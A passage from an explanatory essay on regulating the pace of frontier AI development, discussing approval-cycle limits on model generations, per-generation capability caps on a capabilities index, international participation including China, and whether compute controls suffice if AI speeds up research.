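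Once an approval rule is in force, the argument about obsolescence is much weaker, because the rule limits how quickly new models can follow one another. Suppose developers need eight months of work for each new model and the authority takes two more to approve it. A new generation then arrives every ten months. If AI cuts the work to two weeks, generations arrive every two and a half months, rather than every two weeks as they would without the review. A developer that may have only one application open at a time can train at most six generations a year under a two-month review.

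However, the developer can prepare a larger improvement while it waits, so the authority would also need to limit the gain in each generation. If it approved at most six models a year and allowed each to score no more than 3 points above the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores could rise by at most 18 points a year, close to the earlier trend of 16.4. Since nobody can predict a score exactly, inspectors would have to test checkpoints and stop any run that exceeded the limit.

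The rule also has to cover every frontier developer. Leicht thinks the world would face almost as much risk if even one major developer refused to take part. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American companies' calls for pacing as "fearmongering", although Singer thinks that position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Without China, an agreement would set the pace only for its members, and they might abandon it once they lost their lead.

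Even full coverage might not be enough if AI can greatly improve AI without larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling of progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent AI labour from speeding up research. But he still thinks such a shortage could slow research later, partly because some new methods may only emerge at larger scales. If he is right about that, an authority that controls large runs also controls much of the pace of progress. Otherwise, it would also have to ration the computing power that developers use for research.
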